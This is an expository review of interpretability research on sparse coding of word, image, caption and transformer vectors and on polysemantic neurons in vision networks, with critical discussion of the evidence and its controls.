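Murphy and colleagues had already used the intruder test on sparse word vectors in 2012. Faruqui and colleagues innovated by using more coordinates than the original vectors had. But a typical word still needed about 9% of the 3,000 atoms, or 270, which is nearly as many as its original 300 numbers. Since 300 atoms are normally enough to write any vector in 300 dimensions exactly, the existence of such a sum is weak evidence about the structure of the embedding. The intruder test is better evidence, because the procedure didn't guarantee that people would find the coordinates coherent.

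### Topics that drift through a text

Arora and colleagues needed a reason to expect word senses to add up, because word2vec and GloVe rely on nonlinear calculations. They started from a model in an earlier paper by the same group, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*. In this model, a discourse vector *c* stands for what the text is about at each point. It moves slowly, so nearby words share a topic. The probability that the next word is *w* is

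*e*^(*c*·*v*_w) / *Z*_c,

where *v*_w is the word's vector and *Z*_c is the sum of the same exponentials for the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one word's inner product with *c* is 3 higher than another's, that word is *e*³, or about 20, times as likely.

This connects the geometry of the vectors to statistics that one can count. If word vectors are spread evenly over all directions, *Z*_c is nearly the same number *Z* for every topic. The probability that two words *w* and *u* occur together is then the average of *e*^(*c*·(*v*_w + *v*_u)) over all topics, divided by *Z*². When *c* has length 1 and a random direction in *d* dimensions, the exponent is roughly a normal variable with a variance of ‖*v*_w + *v*_u‖²/*d*. The average of *e* to the power of a normal variable with mean zero is *e* to the power of half its variance, so

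log *p*(*w*, *u*) ≈ ‖*v*_w + *v*_u‖²/2*d* − 2 log *Z*.

For one word, log *p*(*w*) ≈ ‖*v*_w‖²/2*d* − log *Z*. Subtracting the two single-word formulas from the formula for the pair gives

log [*p*(*w*, *u*) / (*p*(*w*)*p*(*u*))] ≈ *v*_w·*v*_u/*d*.

The left side is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than by chance. Older embedding methods factorised a table of this quantity, and the model helps explain why their vectors are similar to those from newer methods.

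Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation's error can be as large as the mutual information, and that it seems larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question. They argue that the embeddings can still solve analogies because they have few dimensions. The few hundred numbers in a word's vector have to fit its relationships with tens of thousands of other words, so much of the error averages out.

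### A word and its average context

To study word senses, Arora and colleagues changed the model so that some topics are more common than others. The discourse vector now comes from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much topics vary in each direction. A single discourse vector generates all *n* words in a window.

Suppose someone collects every window that contains the word "tie", averages the word vectors in each window, and then averages the results. Call this overall average *u*_tie. Their first theorem is that

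*v*_tie ≈ *Au*_tie,

where *A* is a matrix that is the same for every word. The proof compares two estimates of the topic. Someone who knows only that the window contains "tie" should expect a discourse vector of (Σ⁻¹ + 2*I*)⁻¹*v*_tie, where *I* is the identity matrix. Someone who knows all *n* words should expect (Σ⁻¹ + 2*nI*)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors. The average of the second estimate over all windows containing "tie" must equal the first. Solving for *v*_tie gives *A* = *n*(Σ⁻¹ + 2*I*)(Σ⁻¹ + 2*nI*)⁻¹.

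This matrix gives less weight to the directions of common topics. In a direction where the discourse vectors have variance *q*, it multiplies a vector's component by *n*(1 + 2*q*)/(1 + 2*nq*). With windows of 20 words, the factor is about 1.5 if *q* is 1 and 14.6 if *q* is 0.01. Without this correction, common words such as "the" and "and" dominate the average context of any word. For one cluster of contexts of the word "access", the words nearest to the uncorrected average were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After multiplication by *A*, they were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

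Arora and colleagues tested this by computing average contexts from Wikipedia, fitting the matrix *A* on two thirds of the words, and predicting the vectors of the rest. The predicted and actual GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, depending on the amount of text, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix. In the original random-walk model, *A* would leave every vector unchanged, so the improvement from using it counts against that model. They revised the model because of such findings, but the high similarity on held-out words is still good evidence that a word's vector is close to a linear function of its average context.

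### "Tie" as a weighted average

The result about ambiguous words follows from the arithmetic of averages. Imagine that someone goes through the corpus and replaces each "tie" with "tie1" if it means the garment and "tie2" if it means the drawn match. Suppose 60% of the occurrences are garments and 40% are matches. The average context of "tie" is then 0.6 times the average context of "tie1" plus 0.4 times that of "tie2". Multiplying everything by *A* preserves the weights, so

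*v*_tie ≈ 0.6*v*_tie1 + 0.4*v*_tie2.

In general, each sense has a weight equal to its share of the word's occurrences. This is the second theorem.

If the two sense vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector for "tie" is (0.6, 0.4). Its cosine similarity is 0.83 with the garment sense and 0.55 with the match sense, both far above the typical similarity of about 0.06 between two random vectors in 300 dimensions. But if 95% of the occurrences referred to garments, the similarity with the match sense would be only 0.05, so a rare sense contributes very little to the vector.

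Arora and colleagues describe the senses as residing in "linear superposition". This was later claimed to be the earliest use of the term, although connectionists had used the word since the 1980s. The senses of a word like "tie" are alternatives, whereas the superposition hypothesis describes features that can be present together, as clothing and plural are in "shirts". In "he wore a tie", the word means only the garment, but its embedding is the same as in a football report because the sum reflects how the word was used across the whole corpus.

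### Recovering the senses

The vectors in a weighted sum cannot be recovered from the sum, even if the weights are known. For example, (0.6, 0.4) equals both 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) and 0.6 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.4 × (0.3, 0.7), and infinitely many other pairs of vectors give the same sum with these weights.

The vectors of other words help determine which atoms to use. Suppose "shirt" has the vector (1, 0) and "equaliser" has (0, 1). With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), each word needs only one atom. With (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), "shirt" is 1.4 times the first atom minus 0.4 times the second, and "equaliser" also needs both. The first pair is better if the same atoms have to serve the whole vocabulary and each word may use only a few. So Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to all the words at once. They required each word's vector to be a sum of at most five atoms plus an error, and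 minimised the total squared error. Because related words share a topic, Arora and colleagues expected an atom for clothing to stand in for the garment sense of "tie".

Five is a much stricter limit than the 270 or so atoms per word in Faruqui and colleagues' GloVe experiment, but it leaves a hard search problem. There are about 265 trillion ways to choose five atoms from 2,000, and the atoms themselves are unknown. The standard algorithm, which Arora and colleagues used, comes from Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, who note that finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard even when the atoms are known. K-SVD settles for approximate answers and alternates between two steps:

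1. With the atoms fixed, it chooses a few for each vector. A simple way is to find and subtract the best match repeatedly, as Kanerva suggested for sums of symbols.
2. It then adjusts each atom to better fit the vectors that use it, and updates their coefficients at the same time.

If each word vector could use only one atom, with a coefficient of 1, k-SVD would be k-means, a common method for sorting points into clusters. With five atoms per word, the clusters overlap, so "tie" can belong with both "blouse" and "equaliser". Unlike Plate's clean-up memory, k-SVD has to infer the list of vectors from their sums.

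The table shows three of the words closest to each atom that the method found for "tie" and "spring".

| Atom | "Tie" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| 2 | season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

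The method gives "spring" separate atoms for the mechanical part and the source of water, which is impressive because it used only the finished vectors and no text. But the atoms do not match dictionary senses one to one. The sporting sense of "tie" has two atoms, and the season sense of "spring" has at least two. Arora and colleagues say the last atom or two for a word are often mistakes, as the opera atom presumably is for "tie".

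A fixed limit of five atoms per word worked as well as letting the number vary, for example with the word's frequency. A higher limit often brought in atoms unrelated to the word. This happens because the squares of a word's coefficients can add up to only about the squared length of its vector, so a word with many atoms must have some small coefficients. If a vector of length 1 used 20 atoms equally, each coefficient would be about 0.22. That is little more than chance would produce, since the best match to such a vector among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions has an inner product of about 0.2.

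k-SVD returns as many atoms as the user requests, so the number of atoms needs its own justification. Arora and colleagues ran it several times from different random starting points and found largely the same atoms. Merging two sets and removing duplicates left about 2,000, far more than the number of dimensions. This agreement between runs suggests that the atoms reflect real structure in the embedding. But the atoms need not be almost orthogonal. Arora and colleagues report that two discourse vectors tend to look quite different to people once their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which is a much looser condition than near-orthogonality.

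Most coefficients were positive, although the algorithm allowed negative ones. The second theorem predicts this, since a sense cannot account for a negative share of a word's occurrences.

### Artificial ambiguity and dictionary senses

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on artificial ambiguous words, because a direct test would require people to label the senses of many words throughout a corpus. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a new token, and trained vectors for the new tokens while keeping all other vectors fixed. They then compared each trained vector with the weighted average of the two original vectors. The table shows the average cosine similarity for GloVe and for SN, an embedding method based on the group's own model.

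| Pairs merged | GloVe | SN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Merging 30,000 pairs replaces about 90% of the vocabulary. Some decline is to be expected at that point, because most of the words around an artificial word are also artificial, and the original vectors no longer describe its senses accurately. Training all the vectors from scratch with word2vec gave a similarity between 0.86 and 0.92.

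These numbers support the theory, but perhaps less than they seem to, because two words picked at random may differ greatly in frequency. If one is ten times as common as the other, and their vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the predicted average has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the common word's vector alone. A trained vector would therefore pass the test even if the rarer word had no effect on it. Pairs of similar frequency are more informative, but an average over all pairs does not show their results separately.

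The second test used real senses from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each sense, Arora and colleagues computed a vector from its definition and example sentences. They then measured how close the word's own vector was to the nearest weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for word2vec and 0.76 for SN. For a random vector and three random sense vectors in 300 dimensions, the similarity would be about 0.1.

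Random vectors are a weak baseline, however. The definitions and examples all describe uses of the word, so each sense vector should somewhat resemble the word's vector. The nearest weighted sum of sense vectors is also at least as close as the nearest single one, and its weights need not match the senses' frequencies or even be positive. So this test shows that word vectors are related to their senses, but the artificial words are better evidence that the senses combine in the predicted proportions.

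### Telling senses apart

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the atoms were useful in practice, using a task from the 2010 SemEval competition. A program receives about 40 passages that contain the same ambiguous word and has to group them by sense. The task has two standard scores because the F-score tends to be higher when there are few groups, and the V-measure when there are many. The table compares the atom method with the strongest earlier method.

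| | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, two groups | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Earlier method, two groups | 7.3 | 57.1 |
| Atoms, five groups | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| Earlier method, five groups | 14.5 | 44.1 |

Neither method is clearly better. On another task, judging how similar two words are in particular sentences, the atom method's scores had a correlation of 0.652 with human judgements, compared with 0.622 for ordinary word2vec vectors and 0.657 for the best competitor, which had trained separate vectors for each sense. Arora and colleagues used only existing word vectors, so coming close to the best competitor supports their claim that those vectors already contained information about senses.

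They designed a further test called the police lineup. College students described 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words, using eight related words for each sense. The description of one sense of "bat" included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". The program received a word and 20 of these descriptions, and had to identify the ones that belonged to the word. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would have scored about 18% and 20%. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well as the program. With atoms from Murphy and colleagues' sparse vectors, the program's scores were 25 and 28 percentage points lower.

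The atoms were too coarse to identify senses by themselves, so in the lineup the program scored each description by its similarity both to an atom and to the word's whole vector. It also used the atoms of related forms, such as plurals. Most of the wrong descriptions came from unrelated words, so the program rarely had to separate two close meanings.

### Coarse atoms and meaningless ones

About 100 of the 2,000 atoms seemed to have no meaning. Either many words used them, or no words were close to them. Arora and colleagues filtered these out and suggested that they reflect patterns that the model of topics cannot explain, such as grammar and very common words. This is plausible because, once the topic is fixed, the model picks each word independently, regardless of word order. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) later extended the random-walk model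 to include syntax.

Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, found the atoms too coarse when they used the method to help build versions of WordNet for French and Russian. WordNet distinguishes far more senses than there are atoms, and increasing the number of atoms beyond a few thousand only produced repetition. For the French word *dalle*, a flagstone or slab, their program considered several senses of the English word "flag" and linked two of them, one related to pennants and one to paving, to the same atom. They had to add a step that looked for words close to each other, to the target word and to the atom. This step associated the first sense with "flame" and "pennant" and the second with "paving" and "tiling".

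An atom is therefore closer to a topic than to a word sense. Templeton instead wrote word vectors as sparse sums of other words' vectors, so each atom had a word as its label, and added separate directions for grammar. The new vectors were easier to interpret and kept most of the useful information in the originals. Since different sets of atoms can give good sparse sums, a successful decomposition is weak evidence that the embedding is built from those particular atoms. Researchers who later applied sparse coding to image and language networks faced the same problem, usually without a reference list, such as a dictionary's word senses, to compare their atoms with.

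## Sparse decomposition of image, caption and transformer vectors

Arora and colleagues decomposed vectors for single words. Deep networks also compute a new vector for each photograph or sentence they process, which their later layers use. In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) conjectured that these vectors are also sums of a few meaningful directions, and used k-SVD to look for the directions in two image networks. Goh later co-wrote the 2020 essay containing an early statement of the superposition hypothesis.

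### Pictures as lists of tags

Both networks have an encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector into the output. The decoder gets information about the picture only through this vector, which Geoffrey Hinton called a thought vector.

Researchers already knew that some directions in the space of these vectors were meaningful. A researcher named White had averaged the vectors of several smiling faces, and the decoder turned the average into a generic face with a toothy grin. Adding this "smile vector" to the vector of another face made that face smile. Goh went further and proposed that the whole vector is a sum of such directions, or atoms. The atoms work like tags. There may be many, but each picture has only a few, and which ones it has matters more than how strongly each applies.

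The individual numbers in an atom need not mean anything, as long as the atoms differ enough that each one can be detected in a sum. This is already most of the superposition hypothesis, although Goh had no explanation of why training would produce such a code.

Goh used sparse recovery theory to argue that a vector can hold more atoms than it has dimensions. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), the vector (1.4, 1.4) must be twice the third atom if only one atom can be active. If two can be active, it could also be 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second.

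More generally, suppose two different sums of *k* atoms give the same vector. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves a combination of at most 2*k* atoms that equals zero. If no 2*k* atoms can cancel in this way, every sum of *k* atoms is unique, however long the full list is. Practical methods need more room. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give the usual condition, which is that the number of dimensions must exceed a constant times

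*K* log(*N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of atoms and *K* is how many are active. With 15 active atoms, doubling the list adds only about ten to this quantity. But the theory assumes that the vector really is a sparse sum and that the atoms are known. Like the connectionists' capacity calculations, it does not show that a trained network uses such a code.

### Faces

The first network was a variational autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, from *Discriminative Regularization for Generative Models* (Lamb, Dumoulin and Courville, 2016). It was trained on photographs of celebrities. Goh ran k-SVD on the network's vectors, then rebuilt individual faces by adding one atom at a time. The first few atoms produced a generic face, and later ones added the details that made it recognisable. There were atoms for the angle of the head, lighting, sunglasses, facial hair, expression and the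 shape of the face, and many for the forehead and hair.

Adding an atom to another face's vector changed that face in the expected way. This change is better evidence than a readable label because it shows that the direction affects the decoder's output. But almost any direction will change the face somehow, and Goh did not test whether random directions produced changes that were just as easy to name.

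Results from this network should also be read with caution because a variational autoencoder's training pushes its vectors towards a standard normal distribution, which is the same in every direction. If the vectors matched that distribution exactly, any set of atoms would fit only as well as a rotated copy of it, but k-SVD would still return a set. Real training does not achieve an exact match, so there may have been some structure to find.

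The labels are another possible source of readable atoms. Lamb and colleagues trained one version of the network only to reproduce faces, and another to also match the internal activations of a classifier that recognised 39 attributes, including eyeglasses, smiling and moustaches. Goh does not say which version the experiment used. If it was the second, people had partly chosen the features in advance by choosing the labels.

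### Captions that leave things out

The second network, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for photographs. For a picture of a woman holding a dog, it wrote "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen". Goh found four atoms in the picture's vector and labelled them "dog", "holding a cat", "girl/woman and cake" and "woman at counter". The vector for a street scene also had four atoms. One stood for black-and-white photographs and another for people with umbrellas. Goh treated the other two, which had small weights, as misclassifications and left them out.

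Some captions missed something obvious in the picture. The caption for a keyboard with Lego figures mentioned only computer equipment, but the picture's vector contained a keyboard atom and a skateboarder atom, which Goh took to be the figures. Another vector had atoms for scissors and a tie, but the caption described only a man in a suit and tie. Goh concluded that the encoder had detected both things and the decoder had failed to put them in one sentence. Combining atoms by hand gave similar results. A combination that might be expected to give "a statue of a man riding a snowboard" produced "a statue of a man riding a horse". Mixtures of two unrelated sentences usually produced one or the other, depending on their weights.

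This diagnosis is plausible and shows how a decomposition could help with debugging. However, it depends on reading "skateboarder" as "Lego figure", which is easier for someone who has seen the picture. Subtracting the keyboard atom and checking whether the caption then mentioned the figures would test the diagnosis more directly.

Other atoms changed the wording of a caption. One added "a group of", and another seemed to count up to four but also turned aeroplanes into knives, which Goh could not explain. Unlike the face atoms, the caption atoms almost always had positive coefficients. Goh attributed this to the activation function just before the vector, which prevents the vector's entries from being negative.

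Goh ended by asking whether the sparse structure comes from the data or only from certain architectures, and whether the network learned it or an assumption of sparsity was hidden in the design. Goh also asked whether the structure exists in every layer or only in networks with an encoder and a decoder, and whether a sparse sum is how the network represents its input or only an approximation.

### Sentences

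In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues followed the same procedure as Arora's team and Goh, but added a way to measure the results. They trained one network on photo captions and another on lines from films, each to compress a sentence into 500 numbers and reconstruct it. They then ran k-SVD with 2,000 atoms, allowing between 15 and 100 per sentence.

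To score an atom, they took the ten sentences with the highest coefficients for it and calculated how similar those sentences were in meaning. A score closer to zero means the sentences are more similar. On the captions, unrelated sentences usually scored below −3, and sentences with related subjects scored between about −2.8 and −2.2. The table shows the average scores.

| | Captions | Film dialogue |
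|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 |
| The network's own 500 coordinates | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| k-SVD, 100 atoms per sentence | −3.08 | −1.99 |
| k-SVD, 15 atoms per sentence | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| Network trained with only 15 active units | −2.86 | −1.76 |

With 15 atoms per sentence, k-SVD improved on the original coordinates for captions but not for film dialogue. With 100 atoms, it did worse on both. The atoms also became much less coherent beyond the top ten. Ten random caption sentences that used the same atom scored −3.06 on average, hardly better than sentences with nothing in common.

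The score misses some readable patterns because it ignores very common words. For example, one unit in the network trained to be sparse clearly picked out captions beginning "there is a" but scored only −3.47.

Trifonov and colleagues also used the k-SVD coefficients as inputs to simple classifiers and similarity measures, where the coefficients did worse than the original vectors on all eleven tasks. On one test of how closely two sentences are related, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.61 to 0.33 with 15 atoms per sentence. If those atoms were the features the network used, one would expect them to preserve more of this information.

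### One dictionary for twelve layers

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Unlike a word embedding, BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own vector and updates it at each layer. Each layer adds to what it receives from the layer below, so they expected the same atoms to appear at different depths and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They required every coefficient to be positive or zero.

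One atom responded to the word "left". At the input, it did not distinguish the verb, as in "he left the house", from other uses, such as "the left hand". By layer 4, it almost completely separated them. A classifier that saw only this atom's coefficient identified the verb with an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, though the comparison favors the atom because its classifier handled only one word. The word and the atom were the same at every layer, so BERT's processing must have produced the separation.

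Other atoms responded to longer patterns. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples in layers 4 and 6 matched this pattern, compared with 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10.

Yun and colleagues also wrote new text to test another atom, one for lists of adjectives. Its coefficient was 9.5 for the original phrase, a string of words like "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling", and 9.2 when they substituted other positive adjectives. It fell to 8.2 for negative adjectives, 6.2 for neutral ones and zero for an unrelated sentence. The atom therefore responded to more than particular words, but "consecutive adjectives" does not fully describe it, because its coefficient was higher for positive adjectives than for negative or neutral ones.

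These tests show what information BERT's vectors contain, but not whether later layers use the atoms, because Yun and colleagues did not change any coefficients to see how that affected BERT's output.

### A dictionary for almost any data

The main objection to all this work is that sparse coding returns a dictionary whether or not the network's vectors are built from the dictionary's atoms. A sparse sum can partly approximate even pure noise. In 500 dimensions, the best 15 atoms from a list of 2,000 random ones can account for about a quarter of a random vector's squared length. Real data make the problem harder, because similar pictures or sentences tend to have similar vectors. An atom that points towards a cluster of surfing captions will look meaningful even if the network has no separate feature for surfing.

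The early papers had few controls that could rule this out. Goh tested the effects of atoms on the decoder but had no baseline. Trifonov and colleagues compared their atoms with the original coordinates and random pairs of sentences, and Yun and colleagues reported that BERT's own coordinates had no clear meaning. These comparisons can show that atoms are easier to interpret than neurons. None of them tried the method on an untrained network, a test that would have helped answer Goh's question about where the structure comes from.

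Klindt and colleagues tested part of the conjecture without a dictionary. They added an image network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was similar to the vector for a picture containing both. Over ten such examples, the similarity was significantly higher than a baseline. Like the word analogies, this is evidence that features combine by addition, but not that they outnumber the dimensions.

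Later researchers mostly replaced k-SVD with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active atoms. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe when each atom was active, then scored how well it could use the description to recognise new examples. In many settings, including the largest model, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a trained network a new random vector for every occurrence of a word.

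So readable atoms do not require a trained network. They may come from sparse structure already present in language, which random layers largely preserve. But Heap and colleagues also found that atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks, while in random networks they remained tied to one or a few. This makes BERT's atom for "left" more convincing than a typical readable atom, because that atom came to depend on context only in the later layers.

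In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, the atoms were fixed random directions. In another, training could adjust the atoms, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third version fixed the weights that determine when each atom is active. The table compares the scores of these baselines with those of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

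| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few atoms | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions could still learn a good deal, because an atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. The similar scores therefore do not prove that the fully trained atoms are meaningless. But the scores are so easy to achieve that they cannot prove a dictionary contains the network's own features.

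Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and set four types of sparse autoencoder to the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four types found only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, which allows exactly 20 active atoms for each vector, found 43%.

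This was a hard test because *K* log(*N*/*K*) was about 101, roughly the number of dimensions available. For Trifonov and colleagues' 15 atoms, it was 73, with 500 dimensions available. Recovery was still possible when all the features were equally common, since the fourth type found 99.9% of them. One of the others found only three of the 3,200 features, although its reconstructions accounted for about two thirds of the variance.

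## Polysemantic neurons in vision networks

Neurons, unlike the atoms of sparse coding, are certainly parts of the network. During the 2010s, researchers studied neurons in image classifiers by looking at the images that activated them. Some neurons responded to images that seemed unrelated.

### Top images and random directions

The simplest way to find out what a neuron detects is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) doubted that this method revealed anything special about neurons. They ranked images the network had not seen in training, first by the activation of a single neuron and then by how far the activation vector extended along a random direction, which involved every neuron.

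Szegedy and colleagues ranked images by their activation of a single unit and by their activation along a random direction, using a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet. In both kinds of ranking, the top images resembled one another. For example, in the digit network, the top images for one unit were 2s and 6s with a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. They judged the images by eye and did not count how many units or directions were interpretable.

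Their result is less surprising than it sounds, because similar images tend to have similar activation vectors. If one looped 2 tops a ranking, other looped 2s will be close behind, whether or not the network's axes are special.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a better test, which uses images whose contents people have outlined and labelled. For each unit, the method marks the pixels where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, and compares this mask with the outlines of each labelled concept. The score is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept, divided by the number in either. Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, cars cover 20,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The score is only 4,000/21,000, or 0.19, even though 80% of the mask is on cars, because a mask this small can score at most 0.25.

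The test then rotates AlexNet's activation space at random. A rotation mixes the units without losing any information, so if interpretable directions were equally common everywhere, the new axes would match as many labelled concepts as the old ones. They matched significantly fewer. AlexNet's own axes are therefore more likely to be interpretable than random directions, presumably because the network applies its ReLU to each unit separately. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which is consistent with both results.

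### Turtles, goggles and ostriches

The images that activate a neuron most strongly may not show everything it responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes one neuron that responded to flowers, although none of its top nine images contained any. Another neuron's top nine images were all human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion.

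Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked much further down the list. They also used activation maximisation, which creates an image to excite a neuron. A program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats, with a penalty for unnatural-looking images. This usually produces only one kind of image, and if the neuron has several triggers, the image may be a jumble of them.

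To separate the triggers, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that most activated a neuron and sorted them into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimisation from each average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, this produced separate pictures of rows of produce, a cashier and a shop front, which are different facets of one concept.

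Neurons in the middle of the network were harder to interpret. The image optimised for one of them looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it detected "something underwater". But the neuron also fired for bells, human faces and trucks, and starting the optimisation from an average face or car still produced a turtle with goggles. They tried two methods of highlighting the pixels responsible, but one was too noisy to read and the other picked out the outlines of turtles, divers, bells, heads and car wheels. They could not tell whether the neuron responded to several unrelated things or to a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles.

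Looking at only a few of a neuron's top images can make it seem simpler than it is, but looking at too many can make even a good detector seem polysemantic. For example, the output neuron for "ostrich" also seemed to respond to leopards and lizards when judged by its top 1,000 images. Only 50 of the 50,000 images, which covered 1,000 classes, showed ostriches, so at least 950 of the top 1,000 had to show something else.

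### Neuron 4e:55

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, usually called 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* introduced it as a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces, and car bodies.

The article created several images for each neuron at once, rewarding the program both for exciting the neuron and for making the images differ. The varied images sometimes corrected a first impression. One neuron's single optimised image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detected fur. The photographs that excited it broadly confirmed this, and included one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another neuron turned out to respond to many kinds of ball. For 4e:55, however, the varied images had no obvious theme. The reward for variety can introduce unrelated details, such as stray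 eyes, but photographs of cars excited the neuron too.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that it is not detecting "some subtle shared feature", because the images optimised to activate it contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to understand because the weights between them are hard to interpret. If one neuron detects only wheels and another detects only cars, a positive weight from the first to the second means that wheels are evidence for cars. But if each neuron has five unrelated meanings, the same weight links 25 pairs of meanings. A weight of 0.5 might exist because cat faces are evidence for fur, but if the first neuron also detects the fronts of cars, they count as evidence for fur too, and other weights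 have to correct the mistake. Nobody can tell from the weight alone which of the 25 links are useful and which are side effects.

### Formulas for neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to estimate how common polysemantic neurons are. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network that recognised scenes. They used the same masks and scores as network dissection, but allowed combinations of labels as well as single ones. Their program started with the best single labels out of 1,105. It then repeatedly added a label with AND, OR or NOT and kept the ten best formulas, up to a limit of ten labels per formula.

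For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A ten-label formula that covered baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields scored 0.17. The average score across all units rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with ten. Some increase is inevitable, because a search that allows up to ten labels can add more whenever they improve the fit. If a unit's mask and the concept have the same area, a score of 0.099 means that they overlap on about 18% of that area, so even the longer formulas may leave much of a unit's activity unexplained.

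Mu and Andreas then examined a random sample of 128 units and their formulas by hand.

| Judgement | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts with related names | 50 | towers, or bathrooms |
| Related concepts with unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | water or river, but not blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | clean rooms and igloos |

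They therefore classified 31% of the units as polysemantic. For a sample of this size, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way.

The second row shows how much the classification depends on the person judging. A cradle, a bus and a fire escape all have vertical rails, though their names don't suggest it. The dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the program could not suggest this interpretation, and Mu and Andreas had to spot it themselves. Going by the names alone, they would have classified 68 of the 128 units, or 53%, as polysemantic. In some of the remaining 40, the concepts might also share a property that nobody noticed.

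They showed that one unit's odd combination of responses affected the network's output. The unit helped the network recognise clean rooms but also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks trained on the same data did not make this mistake, so the link between igloos and clean rooms seems to be an accident of one network's training rather than a pattern in the images.

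### Shared properties and separate triggers

Researchers have better ways to look for a shared property than comparing pictures. *Zoom In* lists seven tests applied to neurons that seemed to detect curves. The tests used optimised images, photographs and drawings of artificial curves. They also included rotating photographs to see whether other neurons took over, examining the weights into and out of each neuron, and writing a set of weights by hand to see whether it reproduced the neuron's behaviour.

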